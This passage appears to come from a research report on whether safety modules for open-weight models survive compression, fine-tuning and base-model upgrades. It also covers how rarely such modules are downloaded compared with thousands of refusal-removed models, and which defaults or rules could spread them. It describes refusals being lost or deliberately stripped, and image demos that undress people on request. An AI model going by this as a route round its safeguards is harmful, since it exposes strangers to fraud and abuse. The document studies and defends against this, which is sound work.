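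The format made a large difference. Seven of the 11 copies made with GPTQ or AWQ, a similar method, had this hidden loss, but none of the 22 copies in the four GGUF formats with the most bits did. GGUF is the file type used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. In those four formats, which include the common 4-bit Q4_K_M, no model's refusal rate moved by more than three points under the main judge's scoring.

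Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small models with their compressed copies, with the main tests registered in advance. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and a 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Compression had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B in a different test, where Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer for the model. The 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

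Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, and their average effect was close to zero. On Llama, using half of the real error produced about half the effect, and reversing the error's sign reversed the effect. The result therefore depends on exactly how a program rounds a particular model's weights, and can't be predicted from the number of bits. Like Kadadekar, Kaya found that Q4_K_M made little difference. Their results differ on Llama-3.2-3B, where AWQ lowered refusals by 23 points in Kadadekar's study but caused no clear change in Kaya's. They used different prompts and made their copies with different tools.

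Neither study compressed a model containing a safety adapter, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Rounding during compression could distort the adapter's changes. If the allowed values are 0.01 apart and a merged safety adapter moves each weight by 0.001, about nine weights in ten will round to the same value as they would have without the adapter, and the tenth will move by the full 0.01. This preserves the average shift but makes it much coarser. A capability adapter with equally small changes would face the same problem. Keeping either adapter as a separate 16-bit file avoids this, but the adapter is then applied to slightly different weights from the ones it was trained on.

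### A new base model

When a developer releases a better model, people who switch to it leave behind any adapter made for the old one. A LoRA file may not load on the new model. If the old matrix has 4,096 columns and the new one has 3,072, BA has the wrong shape to add to the new matrix. The number of layers may also differ.

An adapter may not work on a new base model even if the matrix shapes match. Suppose a weight in the old model was 0.50 and the adapter added 0.04 because 0.54 gave the right behaviour. If the new model already has 0.58 there, the adapter raises it to 0.62. The earlier layers have also changed, so the same prompt gives the matrix different inputs. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *ReLoRA* that putting an old adapter on an updated base often lowers its performance. Their method starts new training from the old adapter, and has an adapter ready up to 8.9 times faster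 than the methods they compared it with.

Several methods try to move an adapter without the original training data:

- *LoRA-X* (2025) restricts an adapter during training to directions already present in the base model. A drawing style made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 then carried over to another version without retraining, while an ordinary LoRA moved in the same way lost the style.
- *Cross-LoRA* (2025) aligns the main directions of two models' weight matrices and reports successful transfers among Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.
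- *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) converts weight changes between matrices of different sizes.
- Trans-LoRA, which *GRAFT* (2026) describes, has the old model and adapter teach a new adapter, using artificial examples of the task.

Converting adapters for a new base model can fail badly. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an attempt to convert the personal adapters of 19 phone users to work with Phi-4-mini, using a published formula called LoRASuite. The conversion made some of the updates 5 to 61 times larger, and the new model did worse with the converted adapter than with none. The researchers implemented the formula themselves from its published equations, so the original code might do better.

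All of this work is meant to carry over styles, tasks or personal preferences. Among the safety methods, Wang and colleagues limit SafeGene to models with compatible architectures, and each translator in *You Snooze, You Lose* accepts only one matrix shape.

A few experiments have moved safety between models, though not as a trained adapter. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) uses a single direction in a model's activations, much as Han and Takahashi do. The researchers exchanged these directions between the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, and both models became safer without a significant loss of skill. The smaller model did better with the larger one's direction than with its own. This works only if the two models have activations of the same length, and no two of the models first tested met this condition.

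In *CNT*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) copy a small share of the weights, typically 0.012% to 0.24%, from a model with the desired safety behaviour into another. Both models must have the same architecture, so the method suits models derived from the same base better than a redesigned successor. For image models, *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) maps a safety direction from one model to another using only harmless prompts on the new one, so the person upgrading would not have to collect harmful material.

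No published experiment appears to have tested whether a refusal adapter trained for one release of a language model works on the next, so for now its maker has to train a new one for every release. This needn't take much data, since the safest versions of Djuhera and colleagues' adapter used no more than 1,000 examples. Without the adapter, a new instruction-tuned model still has refusals of its own, whereas a drawing style disappears entirely after an upgrade until someone rebuilds it.

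### Noticed and unnoticed loss

Further training, merging back towards a pre-trained model and some kinds of compression damaged safeguards more than skills. When Zhang and colleagues merged separate adapters, skills were often damaged just as much. No experiment allows this comparison for a move to a new base model. In every case, a lost safeguard is harder to notice than a lost skill. Someone whose watercolour adapter stops working sees it in the next picture and looks for a new version or complains to its maker. When a refusal adapter stops working, the answers to ordinary questions stay much the same.

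The same is true when a separate file goes missing. A developer might copy a model to another server and forget the safety adapter, or leave it out because the new software doesn't support it. The model still runs and passes every ordinary test. Detection adapters are a partial exception, because the surrounding software relies on their verdicts and will usually report an error if none arrives. But it won't report an error if the detector still returns verdicts that have become less accurate.

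A few tests won't reliably reveal the loss either. If a model answers one harmful request in five, a developer who tries five has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵) of seeing only refusals. Individual replies can also change without any loss of safety. In Kaya's study, 8-bit copies showed no measurable change in the overall rate of harmful answers, yet the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. So a developer who saw one refusal turn into an answer couldn't tell from that alone whether the safeguard had weakened.

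Kadadekar proposes a warning sign that takes less work to check than a full safety test. Models that had lost refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, and a score based on such changes flagged all ten of the compressed copies with a hidden or nearly hidden loss. It cleared 23 of the 45 copies, so only about half would need the full test. But Kadadekar set the score's threshold on those same copies, so it would need adjusting for other models, and using the score still requires sending the model harmful requests and comparing its replies with the original's.

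## How many people have taken up safety modules

Even a safeguard that survives fine-tuning and compression protects only the people who load it, and few people seem to have loaded a safety adapter. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main host for open language models, which shows each model's downloads over the past month. Safety adapters rarely reach a few hundred downloads a month, whereas one separate guard model reaches millions. Refusal-removed models, which were deliberately modified to stop refusing requests, are also popular. But the counts are rough, and much of the gap between safety adapters and refusal-removed models comes from how many files of each are available.

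### Safety adapters and guard models

IBM's detection adapters have the longest record. IBM lists its early safety adapter for Granite 3.0 on its account page and in *Granite Experiments*, a collection of trial models, and has a separate page for the later Guardian library. Jha (2026) released another detection adapter, *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*. For image models, Visualignment has released three safe versions of Stable Diffusion.

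Guard models do the same job as detection adapters but run separately from the chat model. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* checks for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in text that a chatbot reads. *Llama Guard 3 8B GGUF*, from tensorblock, is a copy of another Meta guard model, compressed for home computers. For comparison, the table also includes a model with its refusals removed, which Civitai compressed and uploaded.

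| Module | Kind | Downloads in a month | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visualignment's safe image models | Merged safeguard | 25, 11 and 6 | June 2026 |
| Jha's guard adapter | Detection adapter | 11 | September 2026 |
| IBM's Granite 3.0 adapter | Detection adapter | 18 | early 2025 |
| IBM's Granite 3.0 adapter | Detection adapter | 66 | late 2025 |
| IBM's Guardian library | Four adapters | 290 | April 2026 |
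| tensorblock's Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 38 | April 2025 |
| IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | Guard model | 14,000 | early 2025 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard | Guard model | 4,494,080 | September 2026 |
| Civitai's compressed Qwen3.6-35B | Refusal-removed model | 618 | September 2026 |

*Monthly downloads on Hugging Face.*

The table omits Civitai's concept-erasing adapters because the only figure for them is a count of likes. The page for Civitai's *SPM* had no likes in April 2025. This shows that it drew little attention, but people may still have used it, since most people who download a file never like its page.

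Some of the low counts have specific explanations. Jha's licence forbids commercial use, which excludes the companies with the most reason to install a detector, and the adapter's subtitle describes it as having "lost an output class". IBM presented its early adapters as experiments. One of its two jailbreak detectors had no visible count in late 2025, and the other showed a 1, which could have been a download or a like. The same collection included a text-search model with 161,000 downloads, so people were using some of IBM's experimental work.

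The Guardian library did better, with 290 downloads, but that count covers four adapters in one repository, the folder where Hugging Face stores a model's files. Some people may have downloaded it only for the factual-error detector or the policy checker. Visualignment's two training datasets had 124 and 78 downloads, far more than its models, so the group's work may appeal more to people who build or study safeguards than to people who want to use one.

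None of these files restores refusals in a language model, although most research on safety adapters has that aim.

Guard models are the main evidence that people install safeguards. Prompt Guard had about 4.5 million downloads in a month, even though people who want it have to give Meta their name, date of birth and employer and wait for approval. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports nearly 36,000 downloads in total for three Granite Guardian models, without giving a period. Some copies of guard models have few downloads. The copy from tensorblock had 38, which fits the earlier point that hobbyists have little use for a program that screens their own requests. Red Hat's copy of IBM's *granite guardian hap 125m*, a small detector of hateful and abusive language, had 172 in August 2026. People can also get both models elsewhere, so these counts understate the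 total use of those guards.

### How many refusal-removed models there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models by the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Abliteration is one way of removing a model's refusals, so the count leaves out models whose refusals were removed in other ways.

In the most detailed study of downloads, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face names, tags and descriptions for terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak". Filtering out image models, classifiers and other unrelated types left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of 9 September 2025. They had about 43.1 million lifetime downloads in total, excluding 837 repositories with no download figures.

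Sokhansanj then tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests. They complied fully or partly with 80.0%, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. GPT-5 judged the replies, and in 99.7% of 300 cases it agreed with Sokhansanj about whether the reply complied. The judging therefore looks reliable, but the 80% figure may not hold for the whole collection, because Sokhansanj favoured large and recent models and picked representatives of different model families instead of sampling at random. The search terms also included "roleplay", and a model trained for role-play may still refuse harmful requests.

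The top five of the 1,303 accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, according to the results, and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. The abstract attributes more than 60% to the top 5% of providers instead. That must be wrong, because the top 5% would be 65 accounts, and their share would be at least 85.8%.

NPR's count and Sokhansanj's predate or leave out much of what 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found. The company searched with 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and looked through everything that 15 known producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 rejected 30% of them as false matches, which left 12,360 repositories:

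| Type | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original refusal-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing refusals or similar purposes | 178 |

*What 10a Labs found on Hugging Face.*

Nobody checked GPT-5's classifications against human judgements, so the number of mistakes is unknown. The number of models also depends on whether copies count, since there are 2.4 compressed copies for each original. Three accounts made 52% of these copies, and one of them takes requests from the public. The company tensorblock, which made the Llama Guard copy in the first table, also made 127 copies of refusal-removed models. People who convert models for home use could therefore distribute safety modules through the same channels if users asked for them.

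A third method produced a similar total but shows how easily a search can include too much. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped the lineage of 17,104 models and their training datasets. They used 1,218 models they had already labelled as uncensored, along with some labelled datasets, to train a program to infer the status of the rest. It identified 11,598 uncensored models. They tested 84 of these and confirmed that all were uncensored.

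However, Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as any model without proper safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. Their most popular example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary pre-trained model that never had refusal training. Adding it to Sokhansanj's collection would raise the collection's total downloads by 44%. The model might well answer harmful requests, but its downloads aren't evidence of demand for models without refusals.

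### Many files, or popular files

Sokhansanj's total isn't directly comparable with the monthly counts for safety adapters, but it can be roughly converted to a monthly rate. Dividing 43.1 million downloads by the 7,771 repositories with download figures gives about 5,500 per repository. If the average repository had been online for a year, that would be about 460 downloads a month.

The biggest accounts raise this average a lot. Outside the top 20, 3,961 repositories had about 6.1 million downloads, or roughly 1,500 each, which is about 130 a month on the same assumption. IBM's Guardian library, with 290, was above that but below the overall average. The other safety adapters were far below both averages.

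Comparing downloads of one refusal-removed model and one guard model is weak evidence of which type people prefer, because downloads can vary widely between models of the same type. In September 2026, the most popular refusal-removed model on Civitai's account had 618 downloads, another had 2, and a guard model had 11.

Refusal-removed models and safety adapters differ much more in number of files than in downloads per file. There are thousands of refusal-removed models, covering nearly every popular base model and file format, but only a handful of safety adapters, each of which works with only one base model or a few related ones. With so few safety adapters available, we would expect low total uptake even if demand for each file were the same.

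The popularity of refusal-removed models also doesn't show that most people reject safeguards. Anyone satisfied with an instruction-tuned model's refusals can use it without downloading anything extra. One such model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads when Sokhansanj collected the data, almost as many as the 8,608 refusal-removed repositories combined. Those repositories made up less than half a percent of the models on Hugging Face.

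Adapters that add a style or skill would make a better comparison, because their users also choose to add something to a model, but the available figures are broad. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and examines the most popular models in more detail. In 2025, models made with LoRA and similar methods had 8.8% of the downloads in that popular group. That share includes more than adapter files, since some developers merge a LoRA into the model before publishing it. The site has hundreds of millions of downloads a year, so a share of that size probably means millions of downloads.

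The study leaves out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, partly because few people other than their developers are likely to be using them. Visualignment's safe SDXL gets six downloads a month, and at that rate it would take almost three years to reach 200.

### What a download represents

Hugging Face's download counts don't show how many people downloaded a model or what they did with it. Someone who downloads a model once and uses it every day for a year adds one to the total, while a company that starts 100 new servers a day, each downloading the model again, adds 3,000 in 30 days.

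Some automatic downloads involve no real use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, the program for running models, which downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain software tests. To reduce how much automatic downloads inflate the count, the study uses internal Hugging Face figures that count each user at most once per model per day. Under that rule, the company with 100 servers would add at most 30 downloads a month if all its servers used one account. The figures on public model pages are less precise.

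Automated systems probably made most of Prompt Guard's 4.5 million downloads in the latest month. The model had 399 likes, or one for every 11,000 of those downloads, while IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 2B had one for every 740. About 1,500 companies each starting 100 new servers a day could produce Prompt Guard's total, as could fewer companies starting more servers. That would still be substantial uptake, because servers that fetch a guard every time they start are probably using it to screen messages. But the downloads could also come from automated tests, as with OPT-125M, and the download count doesn't show which.

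Download counts can also understate use. A company may install a guard on thousands of machines from its own copy, and a cloud service may download a model once and run it for all its customers. This affects ordinary models more than refusal-removed ones, since few cloud services seem to offer the latter. Sokhansanj found only one refusal-removed model among 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers. People who want a refusal-removed model therefore usually have to download it, so the counts capture more of its use than they do for ordinary models.

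People can also get models from other sites. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended refusal-removed models, and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The instructions for 43% of the projects mentioned Ollama, a program with its own library of ready-to-run models, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of models appeared in 30% of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to its being in Ollama's library, where a developer can install it with one command. New projects also became more common before the sharpest rise in the number of refusal-removed models. Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of models available, so a safety adapter that needs calibration or special software may spread less easily.

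### Safeguards that nobody can count

A search can find refusal-removed models because their makers advertise the missing refusals in the name. A safeguard inside a model is much harder to find because an adapter repaired with Safe LoRA or SafeMERGE looks like any other. It may have thousands of downloads without anyone knowing that it includes a safeguard.

Some safety methods, such as Safe LoRA and HyperSafe, have no common file to download because they produce something different for each fine-tuned model. A count of files on Hugging Face shows that these methods haven't produced a popular ready-made module, but it can't show that nobody uses them, since it leaves out private use.

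Use of IBM's adapters is similarly hard to measure. IBM Research offers the Guardian adapters for every Granite 4.1 model, but when a developer builds them in with Granite Switch, downloads count towards the combined model instead of the Guardian library. IBM also has a companion set of adapters, the *Granite Core Library*. According to its page, Hugging Face doesn't track its downloads, so its use could be low or high.

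These gaps make the true uptake of safety adapters uncertain, but they affect some figures more than others. Visualignment's models are complete, ready to use and tracked by Hugging Face, but had only 42 downloads between them. Unrecorded use is more plausible for IBM's adapters, which come with a toolkit that companies may run on their own systems.

### Safeguards in Hugging Face's demos

Another way to measure uptake is to count how many running systems load a safeguard. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) did this in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the research group AI Forensics. They examined Spaces, the Hugging Face demos that let visitors run a model in a web browser.

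In June 2026, researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Hugging Face Spaces for each of 14 tasks. For those that produced images or video, they used a language model to search the source code for checks on inputs or outputs. None checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture, and only 3% checked the output, mostly with the explicit-image detector that comes with Stable Diffusion.

A review of the code could miss safeguards elsewhere. The image model may have been trained not to draw certain things, the software may load a detector automatically, or Hugging Face may check requests itself. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore also asked nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did. Hidden safeguards against this kind of request are evidently uncommon, at least among the leading image editors.

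Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask such demos to do. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different requests in a week, about 73% of which were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

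Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for such Spaces because they hadn't advertised theirs as suitable for sexual images. I doubt this follows. They deliberately recorded nothing that could identify users, so a few persistent people may have sent many of the requests. And since every request failed, some people probably reworded theirs and tried again, with each attempt counted as a new request. The experiment does show that people send harmful requests to ordinary-looking demos, and the developers of those demos had almost never added a safeguard.

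This result covers image and video demos, many of them made by individuals, so it is consistent with Prompt Guard's many downloads. A company that screens messages to its chatbot may download a guard thousands of times, while someone who puts a free image editor online doesn't install one.

### Fairer comparisons

The fairest comparison in the download figures for early 2025 is between three IBM products that came out at about the same time and could all screen messages. The Granite 3.0 detection adapter had 18 downloads in a month. The larger and smaller versions of Granite Guardian 3.1, both new guard models, had 221 and 242, or 12 to 13 times as many. Granite Guardian 3.0 2B had almost 800 times as many as the adapter, but it had been available for longer.

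Far more people could use the guards than the adapter, because the guards aren't tied to one Granite model, so even the smaller gap doesn't show that developers dislike adapters as such. A better test would compare how many Granite users chose the adapter with how many chose a separate guard.

The most useful comparison for refusal adapters would be with style and skill adapters released for the same base model in the same month. Hugging Face could publish these figures, since it already has download counts that exclude repeats by the same user. Hosts that run models could also report how often they load each adapter, which would reflect actual use better than downloads do.

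Researchers could improve the evidence without the hosts' help. 10a Labs searched GitHub for projects that use refusal-removed models, and a similar search for guards and safety adapters would give a comparable count. For safeguards merged into weights, researchers could instead draw a random sample of derivatives, ask their authors whether they had repaired or added refusals, and test each model against its base. The tests alone wouldn't be enough, because a model that still refuses may never have lost its refusals.

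## Who gains from installing a safeguard, and what defaults and rules change

Safety modules might spread slowly even if they worked perfectly. Someone who installs a drawing-style adapter gets the pictures they wanted, but a refusal adapter mostly blocks requests the installer would never have made. The benefit goes to the people a later user might have defrauded, harassed or hurt. The installer still has to find and test the file, and may lose a little task performance and see some harmless requests refused.

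### A benefit that goes to strangers

Economists call an effect on people outside a decision an externality. A person who considers only their own interests installs the adapter if

own benefit > cost

but people as a whole gain whenever

own benefit + benefit to others > cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that installing the adapter takes €20 worth of a hobbyist's time, saves the hobbyist €2 worth of embarrassment and prevents €200 worth of harm to strangers. The total benefit is about ten times the cost, but the hobbyist has no selfish reason to install the adapter.

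Computer security has the same problem. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does, especially when the person guarding a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails. They cite Varian's explanation of why people spent too little on antivirus software around 2000. Viruses at the time typically used infected computers to attack the websites of companies such as Microsoft, and an owner might pay $20 to save their own hard disk but not to protect someone else.

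The security tools that did spread were useful to each adopter from the start. Anderson and Moore cite SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and IPsec, which encrypts network traffic. Both helped a firm within its own network, so firms could adopt them one at a time. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's address system, had more trouble spreading because such protocols may not be worth adopting until enough other people use them. A detection adapter is like SSH because it makes a company's own chatbot safer from the first day. People have even less reason to adopt a refusal adapter than DNSSEC, because it does little for the person who installs it, even if many others install it too.

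### When one firm's choice depends on another's

Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, studied firms whose risk depends partly on what other firms do. They found that when the firms are identical, the stable outcomes across a wide range of costs and risks are that every firm invests in protection or that none does.

Two companies with similar chatbots can illustrate this. An unprotected chatbot has a probability p of causing a scandal that hurts only its own company, and an independent probability q of causing a different scandal that hurts only the other company. A safeguard removes both risks. Either scandal costs the company it hits an amount L, and a company can lose L only once. Installing a safeguard saves a company pL on average if the other company has one, but only p(1 − q)L if the other company has none, because the other chatbot may cause the loss anyway.

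With p = 0.2, q = 0.5 and L = €100,000, the safeguard is worth €20,000 to a company if its rival has one and €10,000 if not. At a price of €15,000, each company will install it only if it expects the other to. An industry agreement or a rule that gets a few large firms to install it could therefore lead the rest to do the same.

For a hobbyist running a model at home, p is close to zero, so both values are too. Other people installing a refusal adapter would not give that hobbyist a reason to install one, however many of them did. So hosts and chatbot companies may follow each other's example, but home users probably won't.

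### Businesses, careless users and hostile ones

The externality argument is weaker for companies, because they often bear some of the harm their products cause. Anderson and Moore compare banks in the United States and Britain. An American bank had to refund a disputed card payment unless it could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks could generally avoid refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. British banks nevertheless spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff becoming careless because they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously. The two countries' banks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

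If the same applies to AI, a company that pays for harm will want a safeguard that works, not just one it can show it installed. But the company may choose a separate guard model over an adapter, and it gains nothing by passing a safeguard on to people who later modify its model. Liability is therefore a good reason to expect more screening of commercial chatbots, but only weak grounds for expecting modified versions of the models to be safer.

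Some people who publish derivatives also remove refusals deliberately, and no default will stop them. Others publish models that lost their refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, and they might keep the refusals if doing so took no effort. Nobody has counted this second group. Models with deliberately removed refusals make up less than half a percent of those on Hugging Face, so if one model in a hundred had lost its refusals by accident, accidental losses would outnumber deliberate ones by more than two to one. That ratio would not measure risk, though, because someone planning harm will seek out models whose refusals were removed deliberately.

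Anderson and Moore describe another of Varian's models, in which some kinds of protection depend on everyone's total effort and others on the weakest contribution, as when each family guards one section of a city wall. Accidental harm from derivatives is closer to the total-effort case. If 99 of 100 popular derivatives keep their refusals, a person who picks one at random will usually get a safe one. Deliberate misuse is a weakest-link problem because a hostile user needs only one unsafe model and can search for it. If each of 100 derivatives independently has a 99% chance of keeping its refusals, the chance that all of them do is only 37%.

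Safety modules should therefore work far better against accidents than against determined misuse. They are still worthwhile, because a company's customers or a teenager using a homework tool can get harmful answers that nobody intended.

### Opting in and opting out

Defaults matter most to people who have no strong view. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, measured their effect on organ donation, which, like installing a refusal adapter, benefits strangers. They asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor. 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% stayed donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when they had to choose without a default.

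The last figure is the most useful here because it shows that most people were willing to help when they had to answer the question, but the opt-in version lost almost half of them. If fine-tuners are similar, requiring them to choose could work nearly as well as installing a safety module by default. However, the question was hypothetical and saying yes committed people to nothing, whereas a fine-tuner who accepts a safety module may have to test it and put up with its mistakes.

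Image demos on Hugging Face are a weaker comparison from within AI itself. The detector supplied with Stable Diffusion was almost the only safeguard in the code that Bouchaud and Semenzin reviewed. But it appeared in at most 3% of the demos, perhaps because many ran newer models that don't come with it.

### A simple model of keeping and adding

Small changes in a default can have large effects when people build derivatives on top of other derivatives. In the following illustration, all the numbers are invented. Suppose a new derivative keeps its parent's safety module with probability r. If the parent has no module, the new author adds one with probability a. If s is the share of one generation that has the module, the share of the next is

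s_next = rs + a(1 − s)

The share stops changing when s_next equals s. Solving for s gives

s = a / (a + 1 − r)

With a = 0.01 and r = 0.9, the long-run share is 0.01/0.11, or 9%. Raising r to 0.99 increases it to 50%, even though authors are no more likely to add the module. When few authors add a module, preventing accidental losses therefore greatly increases its share. If half of authors add it and r stays at 0.99, the share reaches 98%.

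The share can take many generations to approach its final value, however. Each generation leaves a fraction r − a of the gap between the current share and the final one. With a = 0.01 and r = 0.99, that fraction is 0.98, and halving the gap takes about 34 generations. Few derivatives are likely to be that many steps from the original model, so the starting share can matter more than the final one.

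| Chance of adding (a) | Chance of keeping (r) | Long-run share | After 5 generations, starting from none | After 5 generations, starting from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9% | 4% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 98% |

*Share of derivatives with a safety module, using invented probabilities.*

When a is small, building the safeguard into the base model achieves far more than publishing it separately and hoping that people will add it. With r at 0.99, the share of models with the safeguard after five generations is 95% if it was built in and 5% if it was published separately. Each new base model restarts the process, so its developer can set the starting share again.

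The formula leaves out several things that could change the result. It uses the same a and r for everyone, although a bank and the maker of an "uncensored" model behave very differently. It weights every derivative equally, although a few popular ones get most of the downloads. It also counts a module as kept if it remains in the weights but no longer works, as happened to refusals after further training. The value of a might also rise with s if companies copy each other, as they do in the chatbot example. Nobody has measured a or r for real derivatives, so the formula shows which changes would matter most but can't predict uptake.

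### What could raise the two probabilities

| Measure | Whom it binds | Whether it reaches files run at home |
|---|---|---|
| Default in a training library | Nobody, since users can switch it off | Yes, if someone trained the file with the default on |
| Test at upload | People who publish on that host | Only files downloaded from that host after the test |
| Labels and search ranking | Nobody | Only by influencing what people download |
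| Payment processors' terms | Hosts that rely on card payments | No |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Mainly companies that supply such systems | Only through what those companies release |
| EU duties on people who modify general-purpose models | Those who use enormous amounts of computing | Hardly ever |

*Six ways to make people keep or add safeguards.*

### Settings in training libraries

Most people who fine-tune a model use a ready-made library and accept many of its settings. A library could mix safe examples into the training data, run a projection when it saves the adapter, or test refusals before and after training and report the difference. An automatic repair would make a derivative more likely to keep its refusals, and a warning would alert the author to a loss that ordinary tests miss.

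This is the only measure in the table that takes effect before a file exists, so it would cover adapters that people train at home and never upload. A hostile user could turn it off with one line of code, but wouldn't have kept the safeguard anyway.

A bad default would affect everyone who uses the library. At its standard threshold, Safe LoRA repaired Gemma but failed on Llama and slightly reduced Llama's task score, so applying it automatically would sometimes damage an adapter for no benefit. A test that reports lost refusals is less risky because it leaves the adapter unchanged, but it relies on the adapter's author to act on the result.

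Maintainers of libraries and hosts have their own incentives. Anderson and Moore observe that companies building a dominant platform often neglect security at first, because they need to attract other developers and security makes their work harder. A library whose default safeguard slows training or lowers scores could lose users to one that doesn't have these drawbacks. The default would be easier to sustain if several popular libraries adopted it together.

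### Tests at upload

A host could test each new derivative and its declared base on a few hundred harmful requests and tell the uploader if the derivative refused fewer of them. The uploader could then repair the model, label it or publish it unchanged. An upload form with a compulsory question would work like the no-default version of the organ donation experiment.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle to testing language models than their number suggests. Hugging Face had more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to Bouchaud and Semenzin. Assuming each test takes two minutes on one graphics processor, testing all of them would take about 97,000 hours, or 40 days on 100 processors. The largest models would need far longer than two minutes, but many of the files aren't chat models and wouldn't need the test. A test of 400 requests would measure a refusal rate near 50% to within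 about five percentage points, which is enough to detect the large drops that fine-tuning often causes.

An uploader could avoid the test by declaring the pre-trained model, which has no refusals to lose, as the base, or by publishing elsewhere. Blocking every model that failed would also remove legitimate ones, such as models for security research. Only telling uploaders the result would avoid this problem and still alert those whose models lost refusals by accident.

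App stores offer some evidence of what gatekeepers can achieve. The Dutch organisation Offlimits (2025) examined nudification tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It found no apps made specifically for this in Apple's and Google's stores, but a Google search easily turned up websites offering the same service. Excluding the apps seems to have worked within the stores, but the tools remained available elsewhere on the internet.

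### Labels and ranking

Downloaders usually can't tell whether a derivative model has kept its refusals. Anderson and Moore illustrate the same problem in software with George Akerlof's used-car market. A town has 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers won't pay $2,000 for a car that may be bad, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers can't judge security either, so they won't pay extra for it and developers have little reason to provide it.

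A label showing the refusal rate before and after fine-tuning would give careful authors some reward. A company choosing between two medical models with similar exam scores might pick the one that still refuses dangerous requests. The host would have to run the test itself, because authors could exaggerate their own results. The label would also help people looking for models without refusals, although they can usually identify those models by name already.

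Ranking affects people who never read labels. A host could rank models with large unexplained losses lower in its search results, and doing this for a few popular models would affect more users than labelling thousands of obscure ones. Civitai used ranking similarly in 2025 to make content showing real people harder to find, though this targeted a subject and did not reward a safeguard.

A written policy has little effect unless the host enforces it. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without explicit consent, but Bouchaud and Semenzin still found undressing tools through a simple search for demos with an adult-content tag. They also found user posts comparing such services on cost and on how well they preserved the victim's face.

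### Payment processors and Civitai

Companies that process card payments can make a host lose money over harm that would otherwise fall only on others. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that in April 2025, pressure from these companies led Civitai to ban depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, guns pointed at people and altered mental states such as hypnosis. Civitai also stopped people from earning money from content that used real people's likenesses. It told users that "some things have to change in order to continue operating".

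Civitai went further the next month and banned models designed to reproduce real people. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, the company cited payment processors as well as new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media expected the ban to significantly hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a while.

These changes are strong evidence that a host will act quickly when its income is at risk, but weaker evidence that such pressure spreads safety modules. The reported changes concerned what Civitai could host and earn money from, and a site can meet such demands by deleting files or scanning pictures. The banned categories also combined serious abuse with legal content that the processors didn't want to be associated with. A processor's commercial concerns only partly match the interests of the people a safeguard would protect.

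The pressure also had no effect on copies people already held. 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Payment processors have no service to withhold from a site that takes no card payments or a group that exchanges files directly.

### The EU ban on nudification

A law can reach hosts and developers that payment companies can't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

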